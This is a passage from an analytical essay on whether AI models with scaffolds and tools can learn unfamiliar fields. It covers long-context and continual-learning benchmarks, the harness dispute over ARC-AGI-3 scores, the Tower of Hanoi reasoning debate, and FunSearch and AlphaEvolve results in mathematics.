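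Dou and colleagues give reasons to think that understanding was a problem too. They found that GPT-5.1 misapplied something from the context in 61.5% of its failures and ignored something in 55.3%, and many answers did both. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% with contexts of more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longer contexts, solving 16.2% of tasks. A 400,000-token textbook is more than twelve times as long as a 32,000-token context.

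The subject also made a large difference. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks that involved applying laws and regulations, but most models solved fewer than 15% of those with a new mathematical formalism. The mathematical subject is the closest in CL-bench to Byrnes's example of linear algebra, because its concepts build on one another. In a set of regulations, a model can often find the right clause and apply it without understanding the rest. Dou and colleagues support this explanation by showing that models did much better at applying explicit legal provisions than at giving legal advice, which requires them to weigh evidence and judge a situation.

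### Newer scores and stricter judges

All these scores come from models that have since been overtaken, and newer scores are hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page takes its results from the test's public leaderboard. AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench* page, a less reliable source, lists Tencent's Hy3 first with 23.8% and MiniMax M3 second with 20.5%. That ranking is clearly incomplete, since GPT-5.1's original score would put it second. It is also dated 1 December 2026, which is still in the future. We can't tell from it whether the strongest models of 2026 have improved.

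Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and found that its verdicts agreed with those of two other models more than 90% of the time. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the judge, and GPT-5.4 itself passed only 3.73% of the tasks and Gemini Pro 6.56%. The paper attributes the low scores to formatting errors and perhaps an overly strict judge, and draws no strong conclusion. Two judges that agree on 90% of their verdicts can still give a model scores ten percentage points apart, a large gap when the best score is 24%. Comparing results from different judges therefore can't show whether models are improving.

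A related test, *CLBench-V*, adds images to the material. The best of the six models tested scored 0.2847 out of 1. The model that was best at picking up new knowledge from the context was not the best at applying it. If that result holds up, researchers who test models only on facts from the material could misjudge which one learns better.

### Programming languages that few people use

A new programming language suits this kind of experiment because anyone can check whether a program works by running it. CL-bench includes some newly designed languages, but its four main categories combine them with games, mathematics and technical standards, so the 23.7% in the table isn't a score for programming alone.

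*BC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents (scaffolded models that work through a task in many steps) can fix bugs in code written in a real but specialised language for business-management software. With the same scaffold and test version, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 5.3 percentage points more of the bugs than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Its lead was 11.9 points when only bugs fixed in all five runs counted. GPT-4.1, an older model, fixed about a quarter as many as recent models did.

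This is real progress in a language with far fewer users than Python, but it doesn't show that newer models are better at learning from documentation. They may have seen more of the language in training, or be better programmers in general. Researchers could separate these explanations by inventing a language after a model's training has ended and comparing the programs the model writes with and without the manual. They could then remove the manual's examples or its explanations, as Aycock and colleagues did with the grammar book.

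### Learning from earlier tasks

In the experiments so far, the model used material that someone else had prepared. A scaffolded model that works for months has to collect its own material by identifying information as it works and saving it for later.

*Continual Learning Bench*, which is unrelated to CL-bench, tests this in six areas, including software engineering, disease forecasting and strategic games. The tasks in each series share some hidden structure, such as the layout of a large program or the habits of an opponent. Only a system that remembers earlier tasks can discover this structure and use it.

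Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard ranks twelve systems. In July 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first with an average reward of 0.196, and GPT-5.4 ranked second with 0.189. Both used plain in-context learning, without a dedicated memory system. Claude Code, a far more elaborate scaffold running the same Sonnet model, ranked third with 0.185. It cost $38.60 on average, compared with $30.43 for Sonnet with plain in-context learning.

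The differences in score are too small to show that the elaborate scaffold is worse, but it wasn't much better. This may be because the series are short. The 301 tasks are divided into six series of about 50 each, and a large context window can hold much of what happened in 50 tasks. Over months of work the window would fill up, and the system would depend on its notes.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how well agents learn from experience and reports scores from two trials for more recent models.

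| Model | Trial 1 | Trial 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.17% | 47.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.00% | 40.17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.83% | 33.17% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, higher-scoring set-up | 25.33% | 33.67% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, lower-scoring set-up | 18.67% | 24.00% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, higher-scoring set-up | 21.83% | 27.33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, lower-scoring set-up | 11.33% | 10.00% |

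Six of the seven scores went up, as one would expect if the agents learned something from the first trial. But the reported computing was also higher for the second trial. For Claude Sonnet 5, which improved most, it rose from 471 million tokens to just over a billion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from working longer rather than learning. A fair comparison would give the same billion tokens to an agent that had not done the first trial.

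DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about twice as high in one set-up as in the other, and improved between trials only in the higher-scoring one. If the difference was the scaffold, whether a system learns from experience depends on more than its model. That would fit Trott's advice to be precise about which part of a system to credit.

### Different methods for different kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the comparison that found rewritten instructions good for new facts and bad for faint regularities, tested eight methods under four kinds of change. None of the eight was a retrieval system. Besides GEPA, ACE, SDFT and ordinary fine-tuning (SFT), they included the following:

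- SDPO, like SDFT, uses the model's own earlier outputs to keep it from drifting too far.
- GRPO has the model produce several answers to each question and changes the weights to favour those that earn a reward.
- Cartridges compresses documents into a small trained component and attaches it to the model, whose original weights stay fixed.
- In-place TTT adjusts some weights while the model reads an input, and then resets them.

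| What changed | What worked best | What went wrong elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The subject | SDFT, with SDPO also keeping much of what it learned | GEPA and ACE lost earlier gains; the compression methods learned little |
| Facts in Wikipedia | GEPA for changed facts; GRPO for learning them with little damage to unchanged ones | SDFT and SDPO damaged facts that hadn't changed |
| The year of the company reports | SDFT for later years; Cartridges was the steadiest | GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at later years |
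| An email account that the agent itself was altering | ACE and SFT both helped, but on different models | Success fell towards zero in long chains of steps |

GRPO's results show why no method won everywhere. A fact from Wikipedia is either right or wrong, so rewarding correct answers teaches the model the fact. For the company reports, the reward depended on whether the share price rose in the following 30 days. Prices often rise for reasons unrelated to the report, so GRPO sometimes rewarded bad reasoning that was lucky. Cartridges, whose score hardly changed on the Wikipedia facts, stayed between 55% and 58% on both past and future years.

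On the email tasks, Qwen3-8B couldn't complete any chain of more than one step before training. After SFT it completed 40% of the three-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step ones. But SFT trained it on successful runs by a stronger agent, so it was copying an expert rather than learning from its own attempts. ACE's written lessons are closer to what people mean by learning from experience.

The methods didn't all receive the same material either. For the Wikipedia test, the methods that train on examples got 500 question-and-answer pairs about the changed facts, while the two compression methods got whole articles, about 528 for each monthly copy. The changes are much easier to find in the pairs than in the articles. The absence of retrieval matters most in this test, because a scaffold that looked up the current article could answer with the new fact without altering the rest of the model's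 knowledge.

Some researchers are looking for methods that fall between notes and weight updates. *Skill Neologisms* adds new "words" to a model's vocabulary, each standing for a skill, and trains only the numbers that represent these words. The rest of the model stays the same, so learning one skill can't overwrite another. In the paper's tests, models could combine words learned separately. Someone still has to assemble training data for each skill, so the method doesn't let a model find out for itself what it needs to learn.

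### What the model may already have seen

All these experiments depend on the material being new to the model, which is hard to guarantee because training sets contain a large part of the public web. If a test or its subject matter gets into a training set, which researchers call *contamination*, a high score may reflect memory rather than learning.

Kalamang was a good choice in 2023. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 11.0 and 12.7 without any material, so it had evidently learned very little of the language in training. But the grammar, the dictionary and the test are all public, and a 2026 model may well have been trained on them. If such a model translated Kalamang better than earlier models with the book in its context window, we couldn't tell whether it had become better at learning from the book or was partly relying on its training. The tasks in CL-bench are public too, so the same doubt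 applies to any model whose training data includes text from after February 2026.

Testing a model without the supplied material can't conclusively show whether it already knew the domain. In the Digital Andy tests, GPT-3.5 without retrieval could define "wideware" only when asked to answer as Clark. A book in the context window could likewise bring out knowledge that the question alone doesn't.

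Aycock and colleagues also tested two languages that were already in their models' training data. For Nepali, a grammar book made almost no difference to Gemini's translations from English, which scored 42.6 with it and 42.5 without. For Guarani, the book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2. Gemini had already learned much of what it needed in training, so these results alone don't show that it is unable to learn from a grammar book.

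A subtler problem is that a model may already know subjects closely related to the one being tested. GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of CL-bench tasks without their contexts, so almost every task depends on its context, but the ideas needed may not be new. For example, nobody could work out the electron's angle without the table of positions. Once a model has the table, it needs only school trigonometry and some standard physics, which it learned in training, so it can solve the task without learning any new ideas.

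The laws of an invented country are new in their details, but they still involve courts, contracts and precedents, which a model already knows about. Using this background is legitimate. People do the same when they move to another country, and they would also fail a test that allowed no familiar ideas. But success on such tasks is stronger evidence that a model can learn fields resembling known ones than that it can learn very strange ones. When a test alters known facts, prior knowledge can instead lower the score. If the supplied text changes the date of a famous battle and the model gives the real date, it may have understood the text but failed to set aside what it remembered.

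### From answering questions to criticising a field

A test graded with a checklist can only credit what the checklist's writers have already thought of. Someone who understands a field can also find mistakes in it, identify its open questions, and add to it. Byrnes's test requires these abilities, but the experiments with supplied material barely measure them.

One CL-bench task comes close to testing a model's ability to criticize. The model is given the manual for a fleet of delivery drones, and a user asks it to send hazardous cargo in gusty wind with a command that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the manual contains no such command and refused. But it failed to produce a good alternative plan, which the task also required, because it left out the manual's required request for airspace as well as the drone's number and destination.

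Experimenters could test criticism more directly by planting errors. They could change the explanation of *-at* in the Kalamang grammar, writing that it marks the one who eats, and leave the examples unchanged. In the sentence about the dog, *-at* would still be on the fish. A student using both the explanation and the examples would eventually notice the contradiction, whereas a model using only the examples would translate as before, with the same score, and never mention it.

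Testing whether a model can extend a field is harder. The discovery tasks in CL-bench partly test this, because the model has to find a pattern that isn't stated in the context. The ten models solved only 11.8% of them on average, about six percentage points below the other types. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of those based on experimental data and 16.8% of those based on observations. But the experts knew the pattern beforehand and chose data that would reveal it.

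A linguist extending a grammar has to notice which questions the existing examples can't settle, and then ask a speaker. A model that had read the Kalamang grammar could be tested on the same skill. It could question a Kalamang speaker for an hour, and linguists could judge whether its questions were worth asking. Asking for a sentence that would decide between two readings of a rule would be better evidence of understanding than another hundred translations.

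## Test scores with and without tools

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about twice as high on the *Continual Learning Exam* in one set-up as in the other. The model's weights were the same both times, so the difference comes from the harness or from luck. The harness with the lower score may have lacked something any test-taker needs, or the designers of the other harness may have already solved part of the test. We have to look at what each harness contains to tell which.

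The largest gaps of this kind are on a set of computer games called ARC-AGI-3.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit organisation, released the games in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper about them, describes each game as turn-based and played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to work them out by trying things, and then win a series of levels that get harder.

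The designers allowed no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures in the games, so a player can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, movement and purpose. They also tried to make the games different from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. A typical person doesn't solve them all, however. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

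The score depends on the number of moves. If people typically finish a level in 20 moves and a model takes 40, its efficiency is one half, and its score is the square of that, or 25%. A model that takes 200 moves gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and thinking time between moves doesn't affect the score. Besides the public games, there are two private sets of 55 games each. The official scores come from the "semi-private" set, which the foundation uses to test companies' models but doesn't publish.

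At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the semi-private set in one of two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports the results with both.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, and it decides what to put in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed to manage the context window. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read. It also uses *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a shorter version.

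| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

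The two famous figures come from different effort settings, so it is fairest to compare scores within a row. The Provider Adapter harness adds 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, and it costs less in every row. Averaged over 55 games, the best Standard run cost about $475 a game and the best Provider Adapter run about $342. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

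The bottom row is the most informative. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than at maximum effort without the adapter. If that setting really leaves no private reasoning to preserve, then preserving it can't explain the 96.7%, and the rest of the adapter's handling of the conversation must account for most of the gain, at least in that row.

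These are single runs. ARC Prize's testing policy says that it doesn't average scores across runs, so nobody should make much of the difference between 98.4% and 99.9%, or of Astra doing better with no reasoning than with a little. (The policy also says that no run may cost more than $10,000, and all twelve did.)

ARC Prize compares models by their Standard scores because every provider's model faces the same interface there. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Scores from a provider's own harness measure how well a model does with the features built for it. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on its provider's harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did so too.

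### What the earlier test discarded

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its researchers couldn't understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished a Pokémon game, did so badly on simple puzzles. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low scores to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

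The researchers ran the public games again, this time retaining Sol's reasoning and compacting messages instead of dropping them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. They report that it spent less time on each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

OpenAI sells the interface that provides these settings, so it had a commercial reason to publish the result. Still, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format are off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair. He thought providers could use different settings if they report them and the cost.

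The headline's claim that Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has weaker support. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, whereas Opus 5's 30.2% is an official score, and official scores never come from the public games. It is also unclear whether the public or semi-private games are easier, because the foundation's paper says the public ones are and its testing policy says the opposite.

### Whose understanding is in the harness

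The foundation's case against harnesses is strongest when the harness contains knowledge of the game. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people made, so the score reflects only those people's understanding.

Researchers at Duke University built a less extreme harness, developed around a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model could evidently read the grids and send its moves, since it would otherwise have failed in both games, and that the harness contained a strategy that suited some games and was useless in others. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet argued at launch that AGI shouldn't need task-specific human guidance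 when ordinary people manage without it.

None of this applies to retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI built them for long conversations of any kind, and they contain no information about the games. Any knowledge Astra had of a game's rules on the fortieth move came from its training or from what it had worked out during the first 39 moves. The adapter only preserved that knowledge. By the parity argument, this should count against Astra no more than using a sheet of paper counts against a mathematician.

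It may count rather less, because the human testers could remember what they were thinking two moves earlier without any equipment. A harness that deletes a model's reasoning after each move gives the model a handicap that the testers didn't have.

The 62.7% under the Standard harness reflects two abilities, working out a strange game and choosing what to write down for a reader with no memory of it. The 99.9% shows that the model had the first ability almost throughout. A defender of the Standard harness can answer that the model is free to write down anything it may need later, so forgetting a rule it has just discovered because it never made a note is a real failure, and a system that has to work alone for months will need to do better. I think this is right about note-taking, which the Standard harness tests well.

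The agency problem gives an odd result here. The model chose to write the notes in the Standard harness, but it solved far more of the games in the adapter, where the provider's software does much of the record-keeping.

The adapter result is the best evidence so far that a model with fixed weights can learn something unfamiliar. Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. It kept notes on objects, positions and rules in a shorthand it made up as it played. But the designers meant each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, and Byrnes expects models to do well over short periods, in which people can't build many new concepts either. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and says that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals, unlike most of the world.

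### Harnesses for one task and harnesses for any

An agent can fall anywhere between "made for the task" and "general." *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared agents at several points in this range on the 25 public games. All of them ran on Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, with files, a command line and Python.

The most general version, Baseline, used the same code and instructions for these games, for a set of labyrinths and for ordinary computing jobs. The second, Stop-and-report, changed only one instruction, telling the model to stop and report when it ran into a problem or was unsure. A short script replied to the reports with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description, and no human read them.

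In a third version, a script restarted levels instead of leaving that decision to the model. The description of the games already included instructions to restart a level after losing and to avoid restarting otherwise. The fourth version, which was specific to ARC-AGI-3, sorted the records by level and attempt and required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked. It supplied no rules or solutions.

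| Harness | GPT-5.5, high effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, max effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| Stop-and-report | 34.9% | 91.0% |
| Stop-and-report with scripted restarts | 45.9% | 93.3% |
| Specific to ARC-AGI-3 | 53.2% | 97.9% |

The general agent used a harness that contained no information about the games, and it scored 89.6%. OpenAI got 38.3% from Sol on the same games with better memory alone. Running code can't account for all of the difference, because Rodionov's agent also received each board as a picture.

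The specific harness adds about 26 points to GPT-5.5's score and eight to the score of Sol, the stronger model. But Sol had only about ten points left to gain, so the harness added four fifths of its missing points, compared with about a third of GPT-5.5's. It would therefore be premature to say that strong models no longer benefit from such help.

The specific harness adds a way of working. The model already had the files and permission to sort its records by level or keep an account of the game, but it didn't do so reliably enough on its own. Zhong and colleagues found something similar when they had GPT-5.1 list the rules in its context before answering. Telling a model to work this way is like telling students to write down what they have tried, which nobody would call solving the problem for them. Still, a system with general understanding should sooner or later pick up such habits itself.

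Rodionov warns that the setups with higher scores also used more computing. The specific harness used nearly seven times as much as Baseline for GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 1.7 times as much for Sol at maximum effort. Part of the gain may therefore come from thinking longer, and the experiments don't show how much. The one-line change also helped in seven of eight comparisons on the labyrinths, which hadn't influenced its design, but it made little difference in either direction on the computing jobs.

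Adding components to an agent doesn't always help. In a competition for open-source agents, one winning team had its best run with all the extra components switched off (ARC Prize, 2026).

### Tools and notes that a model writes

A harness can also start with almost no tools and leave the model to write its own. ARC Prize ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. Astra built a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then wrote another for combat and a third for patrolling guards. A fourth program checked its predictions against what happened on the board.

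If the model wrote the route-finder, the objection about the designers' understanding applies only to the decision to provide Python, which is hardly specific to these games. ARC Prize says that such results belong to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had neither an interpreter nor a scratch pad. That seems fair for comparing models with unaided people, but it doesn't make the results less relevant to what a scaffolded model can understand.

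Some developers let a model revise the harness while it plays. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system in which a component called the Refiner revises the harness at regular intervals and whenever the player loses or reaches a new level. Each entry in memory has a confidence rating from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule that play has confirmed repeatedly. The rating is meant to stop an early mistake from affecting everything that follows.

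A model can score higher by using notes that another model wrote. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that a small Google model, Gemini Flash, scored 37.33% on its own and 96.42% when it started with notes from GPT-5.6. Agno sells agent software, and these are its own figures. If they are right, they show that GPT-5.6 can explain a game well enough for a weaker model to play it, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list. They show much less about Gemini Flash, which didn't have to work out the explanation it followed. On Agno's results page, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored only 50.10% with notes from GPT-5.6.

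Agno states that its runs at 100% are "warm", meaning that the agent could use material from earlier play. A warm run on a game measures memory of that game, so it can't be compared with a person's first attempt, which is what the benchmark is about.

Vendors' claims need this kind of checking. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, says it got 99.95% from Claude Opus 5 and compares this with the model's official score of 30.16%. Outsiders can't freely play the private games, so the higher score presumably comes from the public ones. If so, the two scores come from different games as well as different harnesses.

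### Long puzzles and short programs

The argument about harnesses predates these games. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need seven moves and ten discs need 1,023.

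The models had to write out every move without running any code. Models that reasoned at length did better than models that didn't on harder puzzles, but not on the easiest ones, and both kinds failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

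Many readers took this as proof that the models didn't really reason. Others replied that very few people could dictate 1,023 correct moves without paper or discs, and that we wouldn't conclude that those who failed didn't understand the puzzle. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alexander Lawsen pointed out that some of the harder river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. He also reported that models did well with 15 discs, which take 32,767 moves, when he asked for a program that prints the moves. He later said that he had written the piece partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but his point about the unsolvable puzzles is correct.

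Song, Yue and Zhang then tested the effect of tools more systematically in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025) by giving models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad. With these tools, the reasoning models outperformed their non-reasoning counterparts at every level of difficulty.

To move ten discs in the Tower of Hanoi, the program moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the nine back on top of it. It moves the nine in the same way, starting with the top eight, and so on down. Someone who can explain why this works understands the puzzle, and writing out a thousand moves would only show that they are also patient. The collapse in scores without tools is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks understanding.

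Solving the Tower of Hanoi with tools is also weak evidence of general understanding, because the program that solves it is in many textbooks. An altered puzzle would be a better test. For example, if the pegs stand in a row and a disc may move only to an adjacent peg, moving three discs from one end to the other takes 26 moves instead of seven, and the usual program breaks the rule on its first move. Mathematicians already know this variant well, so examiners would have to keep inventing new ones.

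In November 2025, a system built by Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their scaffold asked a small model for one move at a time and had several calls to the model vote on each move. A model working alone that got 99.9% of moves right would have practically no chance of getting that far. The system shows that a scaffold can make a model reliable, but most of the understanding of the puzzle came from the researchers, who had put the strategy in the prompt.

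### Right answers from the wrong rule

Models could fail the Tower of Hanoi despite understanding it, and they can also solve a puzzle without understanding it. Suppose a puzzle shows several coloured shapes on a grid, and then the same grid with only the tallest shape left. The model receives the colours as numbers, and in every example the tallest shape happens to have the highest number. A model that keeps the shape with the highest number gets the right answer without taking height into account.

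Beger, Mitchell and colleagues looked for such cases in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They used 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as "above" and "inside", and asked the models for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that happened to fit the examples, or wrong. They varied whether the puzzle came as text or as an image, how long the models could reason, and whether they could use Python.

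When the puzzles were given as text, the best models produced correct grids about as often as people did, but their rules relied on surface features considerably more often than people's did. When the puzzles were given as images, the models got far fewer grids right, though they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Access to Python made little difference on text puzzles. On images, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from under 10% to nearly 30%, probably because a program can read the colours in the picture exactly.

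Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability in one format and understated it on images. A tool that raised the score on images mostly helped the models perceive the images correctly. They had already understood the rule better than their output grids suggested, so the lower score, without the tool, was the misleading one.

These were 2025 models, and scores on such puzzles have since risen a lot. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to be careful with the newer scores. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on the earlier ARC puzzles, the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses, so its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. The paper suggests that developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on worked solutions, until the test puzzles are so close to the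 training examples that the model has little left to work out.

The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones to prevent this. That protects against training on the public games, but developers could still have built many other games of the same general type. ARC Prize also hasn't sorted Astra's rules into intended and unintended ones, as Beger and colleagues did. A game is more likely than a single puzzle to expose a false rule, because a player who relies on one usually runs into trouble on a later level. To check Astra's rules directly, one could pause a game halfway, describe a move Astra hasn't tried, and ask it what the move would do.

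### Aids that hide a gap

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) makes a broader complaint about tools. It defines AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten equally weighted areas of human ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both got almost no points for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what is learned.

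Hendrycks and colleagues argue that users may not notice this because developers work around it. A very long context window can hold a whole project, so the model seems to remember it. Retrieval supplies facts that the model can't reliably recall from its weights, so it seems to know them. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an impression of generality that disappears in tasks that need months of accumulated experience.

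The argument is compatible with a scaffolded model understanding what is in its window, but it is a reason not to infer one ability from another. For example, Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved what the model worked out within a game, and no game lasted long. That score doesn't show whether Astra would be better at its hundredth game than at its first.

Rodionov's labyrinths come closer to testing that. The agent has to find its way through a grid with keys, treasure, rivers and pits. In one condition it started the labyrinth without practice, and in the other it first played seven tutorials in the same conversation, with the map visible, and could keep files and notes from all of them.

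| Model and effort | Baseline agent, change after tutorials | Stop-and-report agent, change after tutorials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, high | −4.2 points | −2.4 points |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | −5.0 points | −8.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | +2.3 points | +2.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | −1.3 points | +1.4 points |

GPT-5.5 did worse with practice every time. The newer model did slightly better in three cases out of four, at two and a half to nearly four times the cost. The system had access to all the information from the tutorials, so Hendrycks and colleagues could say that it had storage without much learning. But the labyrinth's description already gave the rules, so the tutorials may have had little to add. A game whose description leaves out the rules, played seven times with a different map each time, would show more clearly whether a model's own record of its experience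 helps it play better.

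## Research mathematics done by models with tools

In research mathematics nobody knows the answer beforehand, whereas the designers of a labyrinth or an ARC-AGI-3 game know its rules. Since 2023, models with tools have found many mathematical results that no person had found. It is less clear whether they have also produced new concepts, which a system would eventually need to meet Byrnes's demand that it be able to build on a field.

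### Two tests stated in advance

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Ruthenis says that inventing a new field of science would prove general intelligence. Another claim in the same work is easier to test. Discussing plans to automate research, Ruthenis says that a system without general intelligence won't contribute novel results. If so, a new theorem would be enough to show that a system has general intelligence.

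In an online exchange about another test, a reader asked a skeptic about language models whether it would be surprising if a model solved a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition that people found compelling and useful. The skeptic said it depended on the definition, because a short script could print a long list of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", some of which would probably be new and useful. The skeptic would be much more impressed if a model had been the first to think of something like one of the standard notions of curvature. The skeptic's real threshold was a model that made new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needed them.

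The two also discussed training a model on text with angular momentum removed, much like Byrnes's experiment with linear algebra. The skeptic later called this example confused. Physicists had worked out a great deal about angular momentum before anyone had the cross product, which textbooks now use to define it, so it's unclear what the experimenters would have to remove. Most concepts develop gradually like this. Another participant doubted that new concepts were the right thing to look for, because creative people mostly combine concepts they already have.

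If that's right, there may be no sharp line between a new concept and a clever use of old ones. We can still ask whether a definition was new, whether it helped solve a problem, and whether anyone then used it for something else.

### Caps in eight dimensions

In December 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called FunSearch. One of its problems uses an eight-dimensional tic-tac-toe board, which has 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. Each cell has eight coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2. Three cells form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A *cap set* is a set of cells that contains no line. The largest cap set known in eight dimensions at the time had 496 cells.

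In FunSearch, the model writes a short function that gives every cell a priority, and a fixed program uses those priorities to build the cap set.

1. The researchers write a program that goes through the cells in order of priority and keeps each one unless it would complete a line. They also supply a trivial first priority function.
2. FunSearch shows the model earlier functions in order of their scores, and the model writes another.
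3. The evaluator runs the new function and counts the cells in the resulting set. It discards functions that crash or take too long.
4. FunSearch stores the functions that work and draws on the better ones for later prompts. It keeps several separate populations so that one early idea doesn't take over.

A run can repeat this loop about a million times, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout.

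The order makes a large difference. If the program takes the cells in dictionary order, it keeps every cell whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. It rejects every cell with a 2, because such a cell always completes a line with two cells already kept. In two dimensions, for example, (2, 0) completes a line with (0, 0) and (1, 0). In eight dimensions, this order produces a cap set of 2⁸ = 256 cells, while FunSearch found a function that leads to one of 512.

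The researchers also learned from reading the programs. In a related problem, they noticed that one of the best functions the model had written treated the coordinates symmetrically, in four groups of three. They recognised that this symmetry was worth reusing, searched only for sets that had it, and got a better result than before.

### One more ball in eleven dimensions

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a similar loop on larger programs. One problem it worked on is how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The answer is six in two dimensions (where the balls are circles), 12 in three and 24 in four. Nobody knows the answer in 11 dimensions. The best known arrangement had 592 balls, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

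Here the programs were search methods. The model proposed changes to a program, which then had a limited time to improve on the best arrangement so far. If the balls have radius 1, each outer ball's centre must be 2 from the centre of the middle ball, and the centres of any two outer balls must be at least 2 apart, so the evaluator only has to check distances. For 593 outer balls there are 593 × 592 ÷ 2 = 175,528 pairs of centres, which a computer can check.

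| Contribution | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Wrote functions that rank the cells | Wrote changes to search programs |
| Evaluator | Built each set and counted its cells | Ran each search and scored the arrangement |
| People | Chose the problem, wrote the fixed program, read the best functions | Chose the problem and defined the score |

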